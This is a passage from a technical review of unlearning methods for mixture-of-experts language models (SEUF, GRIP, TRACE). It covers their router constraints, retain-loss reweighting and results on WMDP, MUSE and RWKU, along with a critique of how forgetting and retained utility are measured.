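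The test was also easy. The forget score was zero in every run, so it could not show a difference in forgetting, and even whole-model GA lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.035 on this task. Whole-model GA lowered it by 0.24 on WMDP, so the anchor loss could have had more accuracy to preserve there. Measuring how often the router still selects the target expert, with and without the anchor loss, would also have been more informative than measuring MMLU accuracy.

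The outlier experiments of Xie and colleagues showed that localised unlearning can also work without an anchor loss. SEUF's good results probably come more from freezing the other experts than from the anchor loss.

### Restricting the router updates

Zhu and colleagues' first method trains every router and every expert, but changes each router update before applying it so that retain tokens still go to the same experts.

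Write $\Delta e_j$ for the change to expert $j$'s router vector in one training step, and $u$ for the hidden state of a retain token. The update has to satisfy

$$\Delta e_j \cdot u = 0 \quad \text{if the token uses expert } j$$

$$\Delta e_j \cdot u \le \tau - \varepsilon \quad \text{if it does not}$$

where $\tau$ is the gap between expert $j$'s raw score and the lowest score among the selected experts, and $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. The selected experts keep their scores, and no other expert can overtake them, so the top K stays the same for these hidden states.

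To satisfy the first condition, the method removes the part of the update that affects the retain tokens using the expert. If the columns of $X$ are the hidden states of those tokens, and $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the new update is

$$\Delta e_j' = \left(I - X (X^{\top}X)^{+} X^{\top}\right)\Delta e_j$$

In two dimensions, suppose retain token A has hidden state (2, 0) and uses expert $j$, and the update before projection is (−0.6, 0.9). This update would lower expert $j$'s score on A by 1.2. The projection removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.9), which doesn't change that score.

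Now add retain token B, with hidden state (1, 1), which does not use expert $j$. Let the gap be 0.5 and the safety margin 0.1, so expert $j$'s score on B can rise by at most 0.4. The projected update would raise it by 0.9. The second stage of the method corrects this by moving the update along B's hidden state until the limit holds:

$$(0, 0.9) - \frac{0.9-0.4}{2}\,(1,1) = (-0.25, 0.65)$$

B is now within its limit, but the score on A has fallen by 0.5, so the correction has violated the first condition. Alternating between the two stages would converge on (0, 0.4), which satisfies both conditions. The published algorithm projects once and then corrects only for tokens like B, so it doesn't guarantee the first condition. The high routing stability that Zhu and colleagues measured suggests that this did little harm in practice.

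The restriction weakens the shortcut, but the router can still learn to avoid an expert on forget-set text. A forget-set token with hidden state (0.5, −2) would lose 0.8 from its score under the restricted update (0, 0.4), compared with 2.1 under the proposed update. According to Zhu and colleagues, the retain tokens that use a given expert typically span only about 50 of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the router can change in many other directions.

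A stricter version, which keeps every expert's raw score fixed on every retain token, left too little freedom to remove the target knowledge. With RMU on WMDP, it kept MMLU accuracy at 0.68, but the forget score fell only to 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the looser version.

Checking every retain token at every step would take too much computation, so the method uses only the current batch and tests randomly chosen tokens for the second condition. Storing a full projection matrix for every expert would need about 52 GB, so Zhu and colleagues store only the directions that each expert's retain tokens occupy, which takes about a fortieth of the space. Training still takes 1.71 times as long as it does without the restriction.

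It is unclear why the restriction works so well. A frozen router satisfies both conditions perfectly, because all its updates are zero, but it gave a routing stability of only 0.57 when all the experts were trained, compared with 0.96 for the projection. The experts were free to change in both cases, and the projection does not reverse the resulting drift in the hidden states. Perhaps a router that can still change does part of the unlearning, so the experts change less. That would undermine Zhu and colleagues' claim that their method forces the unlearning into the experts, although restoring the original routing recovered little accuracy, which supports their claim. Measuring how far the expert weights moved would help settle this.

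### Correcting the routers once

Zhu and colleagues' second method lets unlearning run without any restriction, then replaces the routers in a single calculation. For each layer, it collects the hidden states of a retain sample before unlearning, as the columns of $U$, and after unlearning, as the columns of $\tilde U$. It then looks for a correction $\Delta$ to the unlearned router $\tilde\Theta$ that brings back the scores of the original router $\Theta$:

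$$(\tilde\Theta + \Delta)\,\tilde U = \Theta\, U$$

The least-squares solution, with a tiny constant $\mu = 10^{-6}$ for numerical stability, gives the corrected router

$$\tilde\Theta + \Delta = \Theta\, U \tilde U^{\top}\left(\tilde U \tilde U^{\top} + \mu I\right)^{-1}$$

The unlearned router $\tilde\Theta$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the correction discards everything the router weights learned during unlearning. It fits a new router to the original scores using the new hidden states. Any forgetting that remains must come from the experts or other trained weights, or from how the new router treats forget-set text.

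The earlier example of drifting hidden states shows how this works. There, a token's hidden state changed from (2, 1) to (1, 1), and the router switched from experts 1 and 2 to experts 1 and 3. Suppose the retain sample also contains a token that stays at (0, 1). Expert 2's router vector was (1, −1), which gave scores of 1 and −1 on the original hidden states. The corrected vector is (2, −1), because

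$$(2,-1)\cdot(1,1) = 1 \qquad (2,-1)\cdot(0,1) = -1$$

The same calculation changes expert 1's vector to (2, 0) and leaves expert 3's at (0, 0.5). On the drifted token, the three experts now score 2, 1 and 0.5, as they did before unlearning, and the router again picks experts 1 and 2.

This fit is exact because there are as many dimensions as tokens. Zhu and colleagues may have been in a similar situation on Qwen3-30B-A3B, since their memory estimate assumes 2,048 retain inputs and the hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. If they measured routing stability on the same inputs, a value near 1 is largely guaranteed. MMLU accuracy is better evidence that the correction works on other text.

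The method accepts a layer's correction only if the corrected scores have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original scores. Layers that fail this check need the training-time restriction instead. Zhu and colleagues warn that failures can occur in deep layers, after very aggressive forgetting, or when the forget and retain sets overlap heavily.

The whole procedure takes 1.21 times as long as unconstrained training. The first correction took about 45 minutes on two H200 processors, and later ones took about eight minutes because they can reuse the original model's hidden states.

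### The methods compared

Zhu and colleagues tested both methods against their implementation of SEUF on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started with an MMLU accuracy of about 0.70. They trained each method until its forget score was as close as possible to that of unconstrained unlearning. These are the results on WMDP:

| Objective | Method | Forget score | MMLU | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
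| GDIFF | SEUF | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| | Restriction | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| | Correction | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| KL | SEUF | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| | Restriction | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| | Correction | 0.26 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| NPO | SEUF | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| | Restriction | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| | Correction | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| RMU | SEUF | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| | Restriction | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
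| | Correction | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Both GRIP methods preserved more MMLU accuracy than SEUF with every objective, by 0.06 to 0.11. With RMU, the correction left slightly more target knowledge than SEUF did, while the restriction left slightly less. With NPO, SEUF also forgot less than both GRIP methods, and its score on the target knowledge did not fall below 0.34.

The choice between the restriction and the correction is less clear. With KL and RMU, the two methods differ by only 0.01 on MMLU, and Zhu and colleagues advise against reading much into differences below about 0.02 in a related set of single runs. They recommend the restriction when thorough forgetting matters most and the correction when computing time is limited.

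GRIP also trains all the experts, so its advantage over SEUF does not come from the router constraint alone. In the earlier comparison with a single trained expert, the constraint made little difference to MMLU accuracy. Both comparisons use the same approximate version of SEUF, so the original might have done somewhat better or worse.

The restriction is also sensitive to its variation threshold. The retain tokens' hidden states vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method lets the router change only along directions where that variation is below the threshold. With RMU, the best threshold gave an MMLU accuracy of 0.65. A threshold 100 times smaller or ten times larger gave 0.59, barely above SEUF's 0.58.

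GRIP again did better than SEUF on the news articles in MUSE. With KL, NPO and RMU, models trained with SEUF scored between 35.1 and 37.6 on questions about related text they were meant to remember, while models trained with GRIP scored between 39.2 and 42.7. With gradient difference, no method scored above 11.4, even though the correction brought routing stability to 1.00, because the objective itself destroyed too much knowledge for stable routing to make up for.

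The result also held on Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models from the SEUF experiments. With RMU, MMLU accuracy was 0.53 with SEUF (forget score 0.25), 0.61 with GRIP's restriction (0.25) and 0.63 with its correction (0.27). Both GRIP accuracies are higher than the 0.598 that Zhuang and colleagues measured before any unlearning, so the papers probably used different test formats, and only the comparison within this experiment is informative.

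Nobody has reported combining the correction with localised unlearning. A developer could train one expert with its router frozen, then correct only the routers in later layers, since the routing would be unchanged up to and including that expert's layer. This would need no anchor loss or projection during training, and the correction would have less drift to undo than when every expert changes.

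## Protecting other knowledge held by the selected experts

Training only a few experts protects the rest of the model, but those experts also process text unrelated to the forget set. The retain loss is meant to preserve their performance on that text, but the router may seldom send them generic retain text.

Xie and colleagues compared how often each expert processes WMDP forget text with how often it processes WikiText. They found that the experts most active on the forget text were often much less active on WikiText, and called this a forget-retain routing mismatch. Localised unlearning is especially vulnerable to this mismatch because it selects experts for their heavy use on the forget set. Their remedy, TRACE (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts), adds a reweighted retain loss to the outlier selection described earlier.

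### Splitting an expert's gradient

Write the gradient difference objective as $-L_f + \lambda L_r$, with both losses averaged over tokens. Suppose the forget set has $N_f$ tokens and $n_f$ of them use expert $i$. Only those tokens contribute to the expert's gradient, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L_f = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{t\ \text{uses}\ i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_t = \frac{n_f}{N_f}\cdot\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t\ \text{uses}\ i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_t = p_i^f\,\bar g_i^f$$

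Here $p_i^f$ is the expert's activation frequency on the forget set, and $\bar g_i^f$ is the average gradient over the tokens that use it. The same steps work for the retain set, and the full gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = -\,p_i^f\,\bar g_i^f + \lambda\,p_i^r\,\bar g_i^r$$

An expert that rarely sees retain text has a small $p_i^r$, so the retain loss hardly affects it.

The derivation leaves out the effect of attention. Attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, so an expert that processed an early token also gets some gradient from the losses on later tokens, even if those tokens use other experts. The split is therefore exact only in the last layer. In earlier layers, the retain loss protects an expert somewhat more than its activation frequency suggests.

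### Why not raise the retain weight?

Suppose the router sends 40% of forget tokens and 5% of retain tokens to expert A. With $\lambda = 1$, the average forget gradient is multiplied by 0.40 and the average retain gradient by 0.05, a ratio of eight to one. Setting $\lambda$ to 8 would make the two multipliers equal.

But $\lambda$ applies to every expert being trained. If expert B has a forget frequency of 0.40 and a retain frequency of 0.30, the same change raises its retain multiplier to 2.40, six times its forget multiplier. B would then be hard to change, and any knowledge it holds of the target subject would probably survive.

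The argument is weaker for localised unlearning than for whole-model training, because all other experts are frozen and a large $\lambda$ can over-restrain only the selected ones. If most of the selected experts have retain frequencies as low as A's, a single large value might suit them well enough. Xie and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 throughout, so their experiments don't show how a larger value would perform.

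Equal multipliers also don't guarantee a balance between forgetting and retaining, because the average gradients differ in size. The retain gradient tends to be small at first, when the model still predicts ordinary text well, and grows as the expert gets worse at it.

### Reweighting the retain tokens

TRACE gives each retain token its own weight. During each training step, it records which selected experts each token in the retain batch uses. The result is a routing matrix $M$, in which $M_{t,k}$ is 1 if token $t$ uses selected expert $k$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$ and $N_r$ for the number of retain tokens, the weighted retain frequencies of the selected experts are $M^{\top}\alpha / N_r$. TRACE chooses weights that bring these close to the forget frequencies $p^f$:

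$$\hat\alpha = \underset{\alpha \ge 1}{\arg\min}\; \left\lVert \frac{M^{\top}\alpha}{N_r} - p^f \right\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \alpha - 1 \rVert^2$$

The second term, with strength $\gamma$, penalizes weights far from 1. The solver starts with all weights at 1, takes gradient steps, and resets any weight that falls below 1 to 1. This means no retain token can lose influence, and the overall retain loss can only get stronger.

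Take a batch of 20 retain tokens in which one token uses A and six others use B. If we ignore the $\gamma$ term, A's token gets a weight of 8, B's tokens get 1.33 each, and the remaining 13 stay at 1:

| Expert | Forget frequency | Retain multiplier, λ = 1 | Retain multiplier, λ = 8 | Retain multiplier, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

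The average weight is only 1.45, compared with 8 for the global increase.

Tokens that use several selected experts make an exact match harder. Suppose A's token is also one of B's six. Giving it a weight of 8 would raise B's weighted frequency to 0.65, and TRACE can't compensate by lowering the weights of B's other tokens below 1. The best compromise is a weight of 5.5, which gives 0.275 for A and 0.525 for B. If no retain token in the batch uses a selected expert, reweighting can't help that expert.

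The published formula has a problem with scale. For a single selected expert, the weight of the tokens that use it works out as

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{p^f - p^r}{p^r + \gamma N_r}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, A's token in the 20-token batch gets a weight of 1.17 instead of 8. The real batches contained 16 sequences. If these had 8,000 tokens in total, the weight would be 1.0004, which is practically no reweighting. Tokens that use several selected experts would get a slightly higher weight.

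Xie and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 10 on the Harry Potter books and found stable results, as expected if the weights barely changed. But they also report clear gains from reweighting, so their code probably scales the two terms differently. Developers who implement TRACE should inspect the weights it produces.

Reweighting adds little computation. One pass over the Harry Potter data took 39.5 minutes with it and 37.6 minutes without it, an increase of about 5%.

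### The gain on WMDP

The next table compares outlier selection alone with the full method. The forget score is again the average over biology and cybersecurity. Before unlearning, MMLU accuracy was 0.595 on Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.567 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Model and objective | Forget score, selection only | Forget score, reweighted | MMLU, selection only | MMLU, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GDIFF | 0.266 | 0.271 | 0.573 | 0.582 |
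| DeepSeek, GDIFF | 0.249 | 0.264 | 0.534 | 0.554 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek, NPO | 0.256 | 0.277 | 0.540 | 0.558 |

Reweighting raised MMLU accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.021. Selection had already recovered most of the accuracy lost in whole-model training, so little was left to gain. With gradient difference, reweighting closed about 40% of the remaining gap on Qwen and 60% on DeepSeek.

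Xie and colleagues report a 9% relative improvement in utility over ESFT, the strongest baseline. Expert selection alone accounts for most of that improvement on Qwen and about half on DeepSeek.

The forget score rose slightly, which is worse, in three of the four comparisons. All the scores are close to chance, and the rises may be noise. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so the standard error for a model that guesses is about 0.012 on biology and 0.010 on cybersecurity.

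Any stronger retain loss would also tend to produce higher utility with slightly weaker forgetting. TRACE never reduces a weight, so it always increases the overall retain loss. A fair control would give every retain token the same weight, equal to TRACE's average. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens.

### The gain on the Harry Potter books

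On MUSE, the gain in retained knowledge was much larger. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Method | Word-for-word recall (lower is better) | Knowledge of the books (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.9 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 0 |
| GDIFF | 6.9 | 36.5 | 57.2 | 19.4 |
| NPO | 5.1 | 34.1 | 62.6 | 37.8 |
| Outlier selection only | 0 | 7.4 | 55.2 | −39.3 |
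| TRACE | 0 | 10.7 | 66.0 | 20.7 |

Reweighting raised the retained score from 55.2 to 66.0 but left slightly more knowledge of the books intact. The final score is higher than the original model's because unlearning also involved training on the retain set, which comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned new facts from the wiki, so the score reflects both preserved and new knowledge. Fine-tuning the same experts on the wiki alone would show how much of that knowledge is new.

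The largest gain appears here, which is odd. As *GROM* (2026) points out, the retain text in this test concerns the same fictional universe as the forget text, so the two should already use many of the same experts. If the mismatch were the main problem, reweighting should help more on WMDP, where the retain text is generic. The tests themselves may explain the difference. MUSE tests knowledge of the retain text itself, so stronger training on that text raises the score directly, whereas MMLU has little to do with WikiText.

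*GROM* describes a gradient-free unlearning method that handled the overlap by using a larger global retain weight, 80 for the books compared with 10 for news articles. Its retained score of 65.6 was the highest among the unlearning methods in the paper's comparison. The model and method differ from TRACE's, but the result is a reason to test a larger $\lambda$ before ruling it out.

The privacy figures are hard to interpret. *MUSE* (2024) defines a large negative value as too little unlearning and a large positive value as too much. But the original Qwen model scores exactly 0, even though it could recite parts of the books. By contrast, *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists −57.5 for the benchmark's own model trained on the books. Xie and colleagues may have used the original model as the reference, in which case a value near 0 means that leakage stayed the same.

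### Retain text from a neighbouring subject

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by choosing retain text closer to the forget set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the WMDP questions and RMU, collected such text for biology and cybersecurity. The biology set consists of general biology papers, excluding those in the forget set and those that match keywords from the WMDP questions.

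The benchmark's creators then used WikiText as the retain text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. Similar text could reteach the model the removed knowledge. With WikiText, RMU preserved the MMLU scores for college biology and college computer science, but greatly reduced those for virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets. The benchmark's creators therefore encourage later work to use the subject-specific text.

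Whole-model gradient difference with the specialised text did about as well as TRACE with WikiText, so Xie and colleagues present TRACE as a way to avoid collecting specialised data. They did not report results for TRACE with the specialised text, a combination that might do better than either.

The two approaches may also protect different knowledge even if their MMLU scores are similar. Reweighting gives more weight to the WikiText tokens that use a selected expert. If those tokens are mainly numerals or technical abbreviations, training will preserve the expert's ability to handle them but may still damage neighbouring knowledge of virology. Training on text about virology would protect that knowledge directly.

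Average MMLU accuracy isn't enough to determine whether the selected experts have kept their other knowledge. Virology and computer security are two of its 57 subjects, so a drop of 0.30 in both would lower the average by only about 0.01.

Experiments on dense models show that average accuracy can miss much of the damage to other knowledge. With WikiText as retain data, Ling and colleagues found that RMU lowered the MMLU accuracy of Zephyr-7B only from 58.1% to 56.5%. When they placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question, the drop was from 55.9% to 29.5%. Their own method, which moves the hidden states of forget tokens towards those of nearby retain tokens rather than towards noise, reached 42.2% with the same retain text. Protecting other knowledge therefore depends on the forget loss as well as the retain text.

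Neighbouring text sometimes makes only a small difference. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), a study of removing knowledge about particular entities, replacing neighbouring text with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.584 to 0.564 with one objective and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

Retain text can also be too narrow. On the cybersecurity task, *CLUE* (2025) compared retain sets made from specific tasks with one made from MMLU data. A single task allowed more forgetting but preserved less MMLU accuracy, and seven tasks were needed to match the MMLU data. The comparison favours the MMLU data because the test came from the same source, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a single neighbouring subject.

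A mixture of text sources is a reasonable default. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that both WMDP's own texts and WikiText were difficult to use, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. Its experiments ended up using half WikiText and half questions and answers that a language model wrote from WMDP's retain text.

### When each approach is practical

Specialised retain text is practical when a subject has a lot of harmless writing that a developer can separate from the dangerous part, as in biology or cybersecurity. It is probably worth the effort when people will keep using the model for related work, such as defending computer systems.

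Such text may not exist for other requests. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) gives private information, outdated professional knowledge, and backdoors hidden in rare behaviours as examples. Even where suitable text exists, collecting it delays the response to a deletion request (*CURaTE*, 2026). Reweighting suits these cases better because it needs only generic text and access to the routers.

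However, such requests often come with small forget sets, which make the routing statistics noisy. A wrong estimate can cause TRACE both to select the wrong experts and to give retain tokens the wrong weights.

The estimate of the retain frequency is also noisy. If the true retain frequency is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.007. For a forget frequency of 0.40, the weight needed to match it should be 8, but this error could easily put it anywhere from 7 to 9.3. Larger retain batches would be an easy way to reduce the error because generic text is plentiful, but they can't make up for a forget set that is too small.

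## Measuring forgetting against retained utility

A model that answers every question with the same letter scores about 0.25 on WMDP, which looks like perfect unlearning. This has probably happened in published experiments. When Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent (GA) to DeepSeek-V2-Lite using LoRA, the model scored 0.2657 on the cybersecurity questions and 0.2295 on MMLU. Xie and colleagues report the same two scores for Qwen1.5-MoE after whole-model gradient difference. Two different models would be unlikely to get identical scores to four decimal places on both tests unless they gave the same letter for every question, because their scores would then depend only on the answer key.

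A fair comparison needs to measure both forgetting and retained utility, because a broken model can get a good forget score and a model that has forgotten nothing can have high utility. Both measures also need scales that are comparable across models.

### Converting scores into shares

Write $F_0$ and $F_1$ for the forget scores before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ for the MMLU accuracies. With $c$ for the forget score of a model that knows nothing (0.25 on WMDP and 0 on RWKU), the share of knowledge removed and the share of utility kept are

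$$\text{removed} = \frac{F_0-F_1}{F_0-c} \qquad\qquad \text{kept} = \frac{U_1-0.25}{U_0-0.25}$$

For multiple-choice tests, these formulas follow from assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$, so $k$ equals the accuracy above chance divided by 0.75. By this measure, Qwen1.5-MoE knew about 23% of the cybersecurity answers before unlearning. Real models also have partial knowledge, such as knowing that two of the options are wrong, so the shares are approximate.

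These are the calculations for RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE and WMDP, where the model started with a forget score of 0.419 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.598:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | (0.419 − 0.261) / 0.169 = 93% | (0.356 − 0.25) / 0.348 = 30% |
| RMU with SEUF | (0.419 − 0.254) / 0.169 = 98% | (0.535 − 0.25) / 0.348 = 82% |

After correcting for guessing, SEUF nearly tripled the share of utility kept. Dividing the MMLU score after unlearning by the score before it gives 60% without SEUF and 89% with it, but this ratio hides much of the damage because a model that only guessed would appear to keep 42%.

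The difference in forgetting is too small to interpret. A cybersecurity score near chance has a standard error of about 0.010. This makes the error in the share removed 6 percentage points on Qwen and 7 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has a smaller margin above chance to lose. The error in the share kept is only about 1 point because MMLU has many more questions.

### SEUF's results on both measures

The next table gives the main results of Zhuang and colleagues. Each cell shows the forget score followed by MMLU accuracy. A dash means no separate forget score is available.

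| Method | Qwen, WMDP | DeepSeek, WMDP | Qwen, RWKU | DeepSeek, RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.419 / 0.598 | 0.380 / 0.555 | 0.424 / 0.598 | 0.538 / 0.555 |
| GA | 0.295 / 0.339 | 0.246 / 0.315 | 0.008 / 0.485 | 0.084 / 0.520 |
| GA with SEUF | 0.299 / 0.501 | 0.270 / 0.510 | 0.006 / 0.571 | 0 / 0.549 |
| GDIFF | 0.296 / 0.297 | 0.290 / 0.393 | 0.070 / 0.530 | 0.190 / 0.350 |
| GDIFF with SEUF | 0.245 / 0.530 | – / 0.490 | – / 0.599 | 0 / 0.525 |
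| NPO | 0.345 / 0.461 | 0.320 / 0.470 | 0 / 0.372 | 0.097 / 0.539 |
| NPO with SEUF | 0.320 / 0.547 | 0.290 / 0.479 | 0.002 / 0.543 | 0 / 0.548 |
| RMU | 0.261 / 0.356 | 0.253 / 0.454 | 0.020 / 0.242 | 0.001 / 0.511 |
| RMU with SEUF | 0.254 / 0.535 | 0.286 / 0.542 | 0.072 / 0.598 | 0.013 / 0.539 |
| GA with LoRA | 0.246 / 0.269 | 0.266 / 0.230 | 0 / 0.269 | 0 / 0.230 |
| GA with ESFT | 0.315 / 0.451 | 0.274 / 0.511 | – / 0.443 | – / 0.500 |

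The same results are given here as percentages, first of knowledge removed and then of utility kept. Scores below chance can push the first above 100% or the second below 0%.

| Method | Qwen, WMDP | DeepSeek, WMDP | Qwen, RWKU | DeepSeek, RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 73 / 26 | 103 / 21 | 98 / 68 | 84 / 88 |
| GA with SEUF | 71 / 72 | 85 / 85 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 98 |
| GDIFF | 73 / 13 | 69 / 47 | 84 / 80 | 65 / 33 |
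| GDIFF with SEUF | 103 / 80 | – / 79 | – / 100 | 100 / 90 |
| NPO | 44 / 61 | 46 / 72 | 100 / 35 | 82 / 95 |
| NPO with SEUF | 59 / 85 | 69 / 75 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 98 |
| RMU | 93 / 30 | 98 / 67 | 95 / −2 | 100 / 86 |
| RMU with SEUF | 98 / 82 | 72 / 96 | 83 / 100 | 98 / 95 |
| GA with LoRA | 102 / 5 | 88 / −7 | 100 / 5 | 100 / −6 |
| GA with ESFT | 62 / 58 | 82 / 86 | – / 56 | – / 82 |

In all 16 comparisons using the same objective, MMLU accuracy was higher with SEUF than without it. The median gain was about 0.09, with a range from 0.009 (NPO on DeepSeek) to 0.356 (RMU on Qwen and RWKU). SEUF improved the forget score in eight of the 14 comparisons that had both forget scores and worsened it in six, though several of these changes were tiny.

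SEUF improved both measures most clearly when combined with GDIFF and NPO for Qwen on WMDP, and with GA, GDIFF and NPO for DeepSeek on RWKU. For DeepSeek on WMDP, it increased the share of knowledge that NPO removed from 46% to 69%, with almost no change in utility. NPO still left much of the WMDP knowledge in both models, so its utility figures are not directly comparable with those of RMU.

With RMU on DeepSeek and WMDP, SEUF preserved more utility but weakened forgetting. The share of utility kept rose from 67% to 96%, while the forget score rose from 0.253 to 0.286, meaning that the share of target knowledge removed fell from 98% to 72%. The rise in the forget score is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably more than noise in the questions.

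Neither result is better on both measures, but a rough calculation favours SEUF. If RMU alone lost utility in proportion to the knowledge it removed, it would have kept about 75% of the model's utility after removing 72% of the knowledge. SEUF kept 96% at that level. This comparison depends on the assumption of proportional loss, and a developer who needed to remove nearly all the hazardous knowledge still couldn't use the SEUF model as it stood.

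The largest gain in utility came with weaker forgetting. In their abstract, Zhuang and colleagues claim improvements of up to 35% in utility and up to 5% in forgetting. The 35% matches RMU on Qwen with the RWKU benchmark, where MMLU accuracy rose by 35 percentage points while the share of knowledge removed fell from 95% to 83%. The accuracy gain was so large because RMU alone had reduced the model to chance. The 5% matches a different run, GDIFF on Qwen with the WMDP benchmark.

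Under gradient ascent, SEUF clearly did better than LoRA, which left utility at about chance on both models and both tests. Gradient ascent has no retain loss, so this result is weak evidence about how LoRA would do with an objective that has one. On WMDP, SEUF also beat ESFT on both measures on Qwen, but the two methods were still nearly tied on the other two models when compared by shares. On Mixtral, where the larger starting score of 0.523 makes the shares more precise, SEUF removed 96% and kept 88%, compared with 97% and 89% for ESFT.

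### Why forget scores should match

Unlearning usually removes more knowledge and reduces utility further as training continues. A published result is therefore one point on a run's curve of forgetting against retained utility, and the choice of when to stop training can affect it as much as the choice of method.

Suppose two methods have these results at successive checkpoints:

| Knowledge removed | Utility kept by method A | Utility kept by method B |
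|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 96% |
| 75% | 85% | 88% |
| 90% | 65% | 76% |
| 98% | 40% | 50% |

Method B retains more utility than method A at every level of forgetting. But if a researcher selects the checkpoint with the highest sum of target knowledge removed and utility kept, method A scores 75% removed and 85% kept, while method B scores 90% removed and 76% kept. These results suggest a trade-off, with A ahead on utility and B ahead on forgetting.

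Zhuang and colleagues give no formula for the "best balance" they used to choose checkpoints. They appear to have judged it on the same questions they used to report results, which makes checkpoints that scored well by chance look better than they are. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 0.25 and independent errors of 0.010, the lowest score would be about 0.235 on average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real bias is probably smaller.

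Zhu and colleagues instead compared utility at matched forget scores, between 0.24 and 0.28 for gradient difference, KL and RMU. The main results omit a WMDP score for the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the remaining differences can't be converted into shares.

Without GRIP, NPO did not reach the common level, stopping at 0.33 when unconstrained and 0.34 with SEUF. GRIP still has the advantage because it both removed more knowledge and kept more utility, but the size of its utility gain was not measured at equal levels of forgetting.

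A researcher can also match utility and compare forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

They lower $\alpha$ until the mixed model regains the required performance on other data, then measure how much of the target knowledge is still missing. In one comparison on dense models, GA had removed more but NPO had retained more, so neither was clearly better. After the adjustment, NPO performed better. They also found that carefully tuned older methods, such as variants of GA, could compete with newer ones.

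*GRU* (2025) repeats this comparison at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance instead of at a single level. For SEUF, the mixing would take little compute because only one expert and its router have changed. But a router halfway between two versions may select experts that neither version would, so the method needs testing on mixture-of-experts models.

Another option is to set a threshold for each measure. In *CALIBURN* (2026), a method passes if it achieves over 80% of RMU's forgetting and loses no more than 15% of utility. Both RMU results on DeepSeek and WMDP fail this test when utility loss is measured relative to the original score. RMU alone lost 18% of MMLU accuracy, and RMU with SEUF achieved only 74% of RMU's forgetting. GA passes with either SEUF or ESFT. This kind of rule helps decide whether a model is acceptable, but small changes to the thresholds can change the result.

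### The trade-off during training

Zhu and colleagues also used RMU to unlearn the news articles in MUSE and plotted checkpoints throughout training, with word-for-word recall of the forgotten articles on one axis and knowledge of related text on the other.

At every level of forgetting, the models trained with GRIP retained more knowledge than the unconstrained models. Utility declined gradually under GRIP, whereas unconstrained training of the whole model removed much of its utility before much forgetting had taken place. Stopping the unconstrained training sooner would therefore not have prevented the loss.

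The curves are more informative than the final scores because all the RMU methods ended at or near zero on word-for-word recall. A model that reached zero early and kept training could lose more utility without appearing to forget more. GRIP also led at intermediate checkpoints, so this can't fully explain its advantage.

But the curves cover only one objective and one test, and they compare GRIP with unconstrained training rather than with SEUF. SEUF's final score on related text was 35.1, much closer to GRIP's 39.2 and 40.5 than to RMU alone, at 14.2. A curve for SEUF would show whether that smaller gap is present throughout training.

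### Why figures do not carry over between papers

Measured accuracy for the same model can vary by about 0.005 even before unlearning. For the chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhuang and colleagues measured 0.4192 on the cybersecurity questions and 0.5979 on MMLU, while Xie and colleagues measured 0.4243 and 0.5954. For the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues report an MMLU accuracy of 0.5500 in one table and 0.5548 in another.

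Prompt format has a much larger effect. With worked examples in the prompt, the unconstrained models of Zhu and colleagues kept 46% to 69% of the original MMLU score, and the GRIP models kept 73% to 94%. Without examples, the unconstrained models kept about 66% and the GRIP models kept 86% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results.

The GRIP paper's reference score for dense models is also doubtful. The paper lists an MMLU accuracy of 0.70 after unlearning and attributes it to *The WMDP Benchmark*, where the unlearned model was Zephyr-7B. But in *RA²*, a later study, Ling and colleagues measured only 0.581 for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning. GRIP's own 0.65 or 0.66 is close to 0.70, but that is not good evidence that GRIP matches the utility of unlearned dense models.

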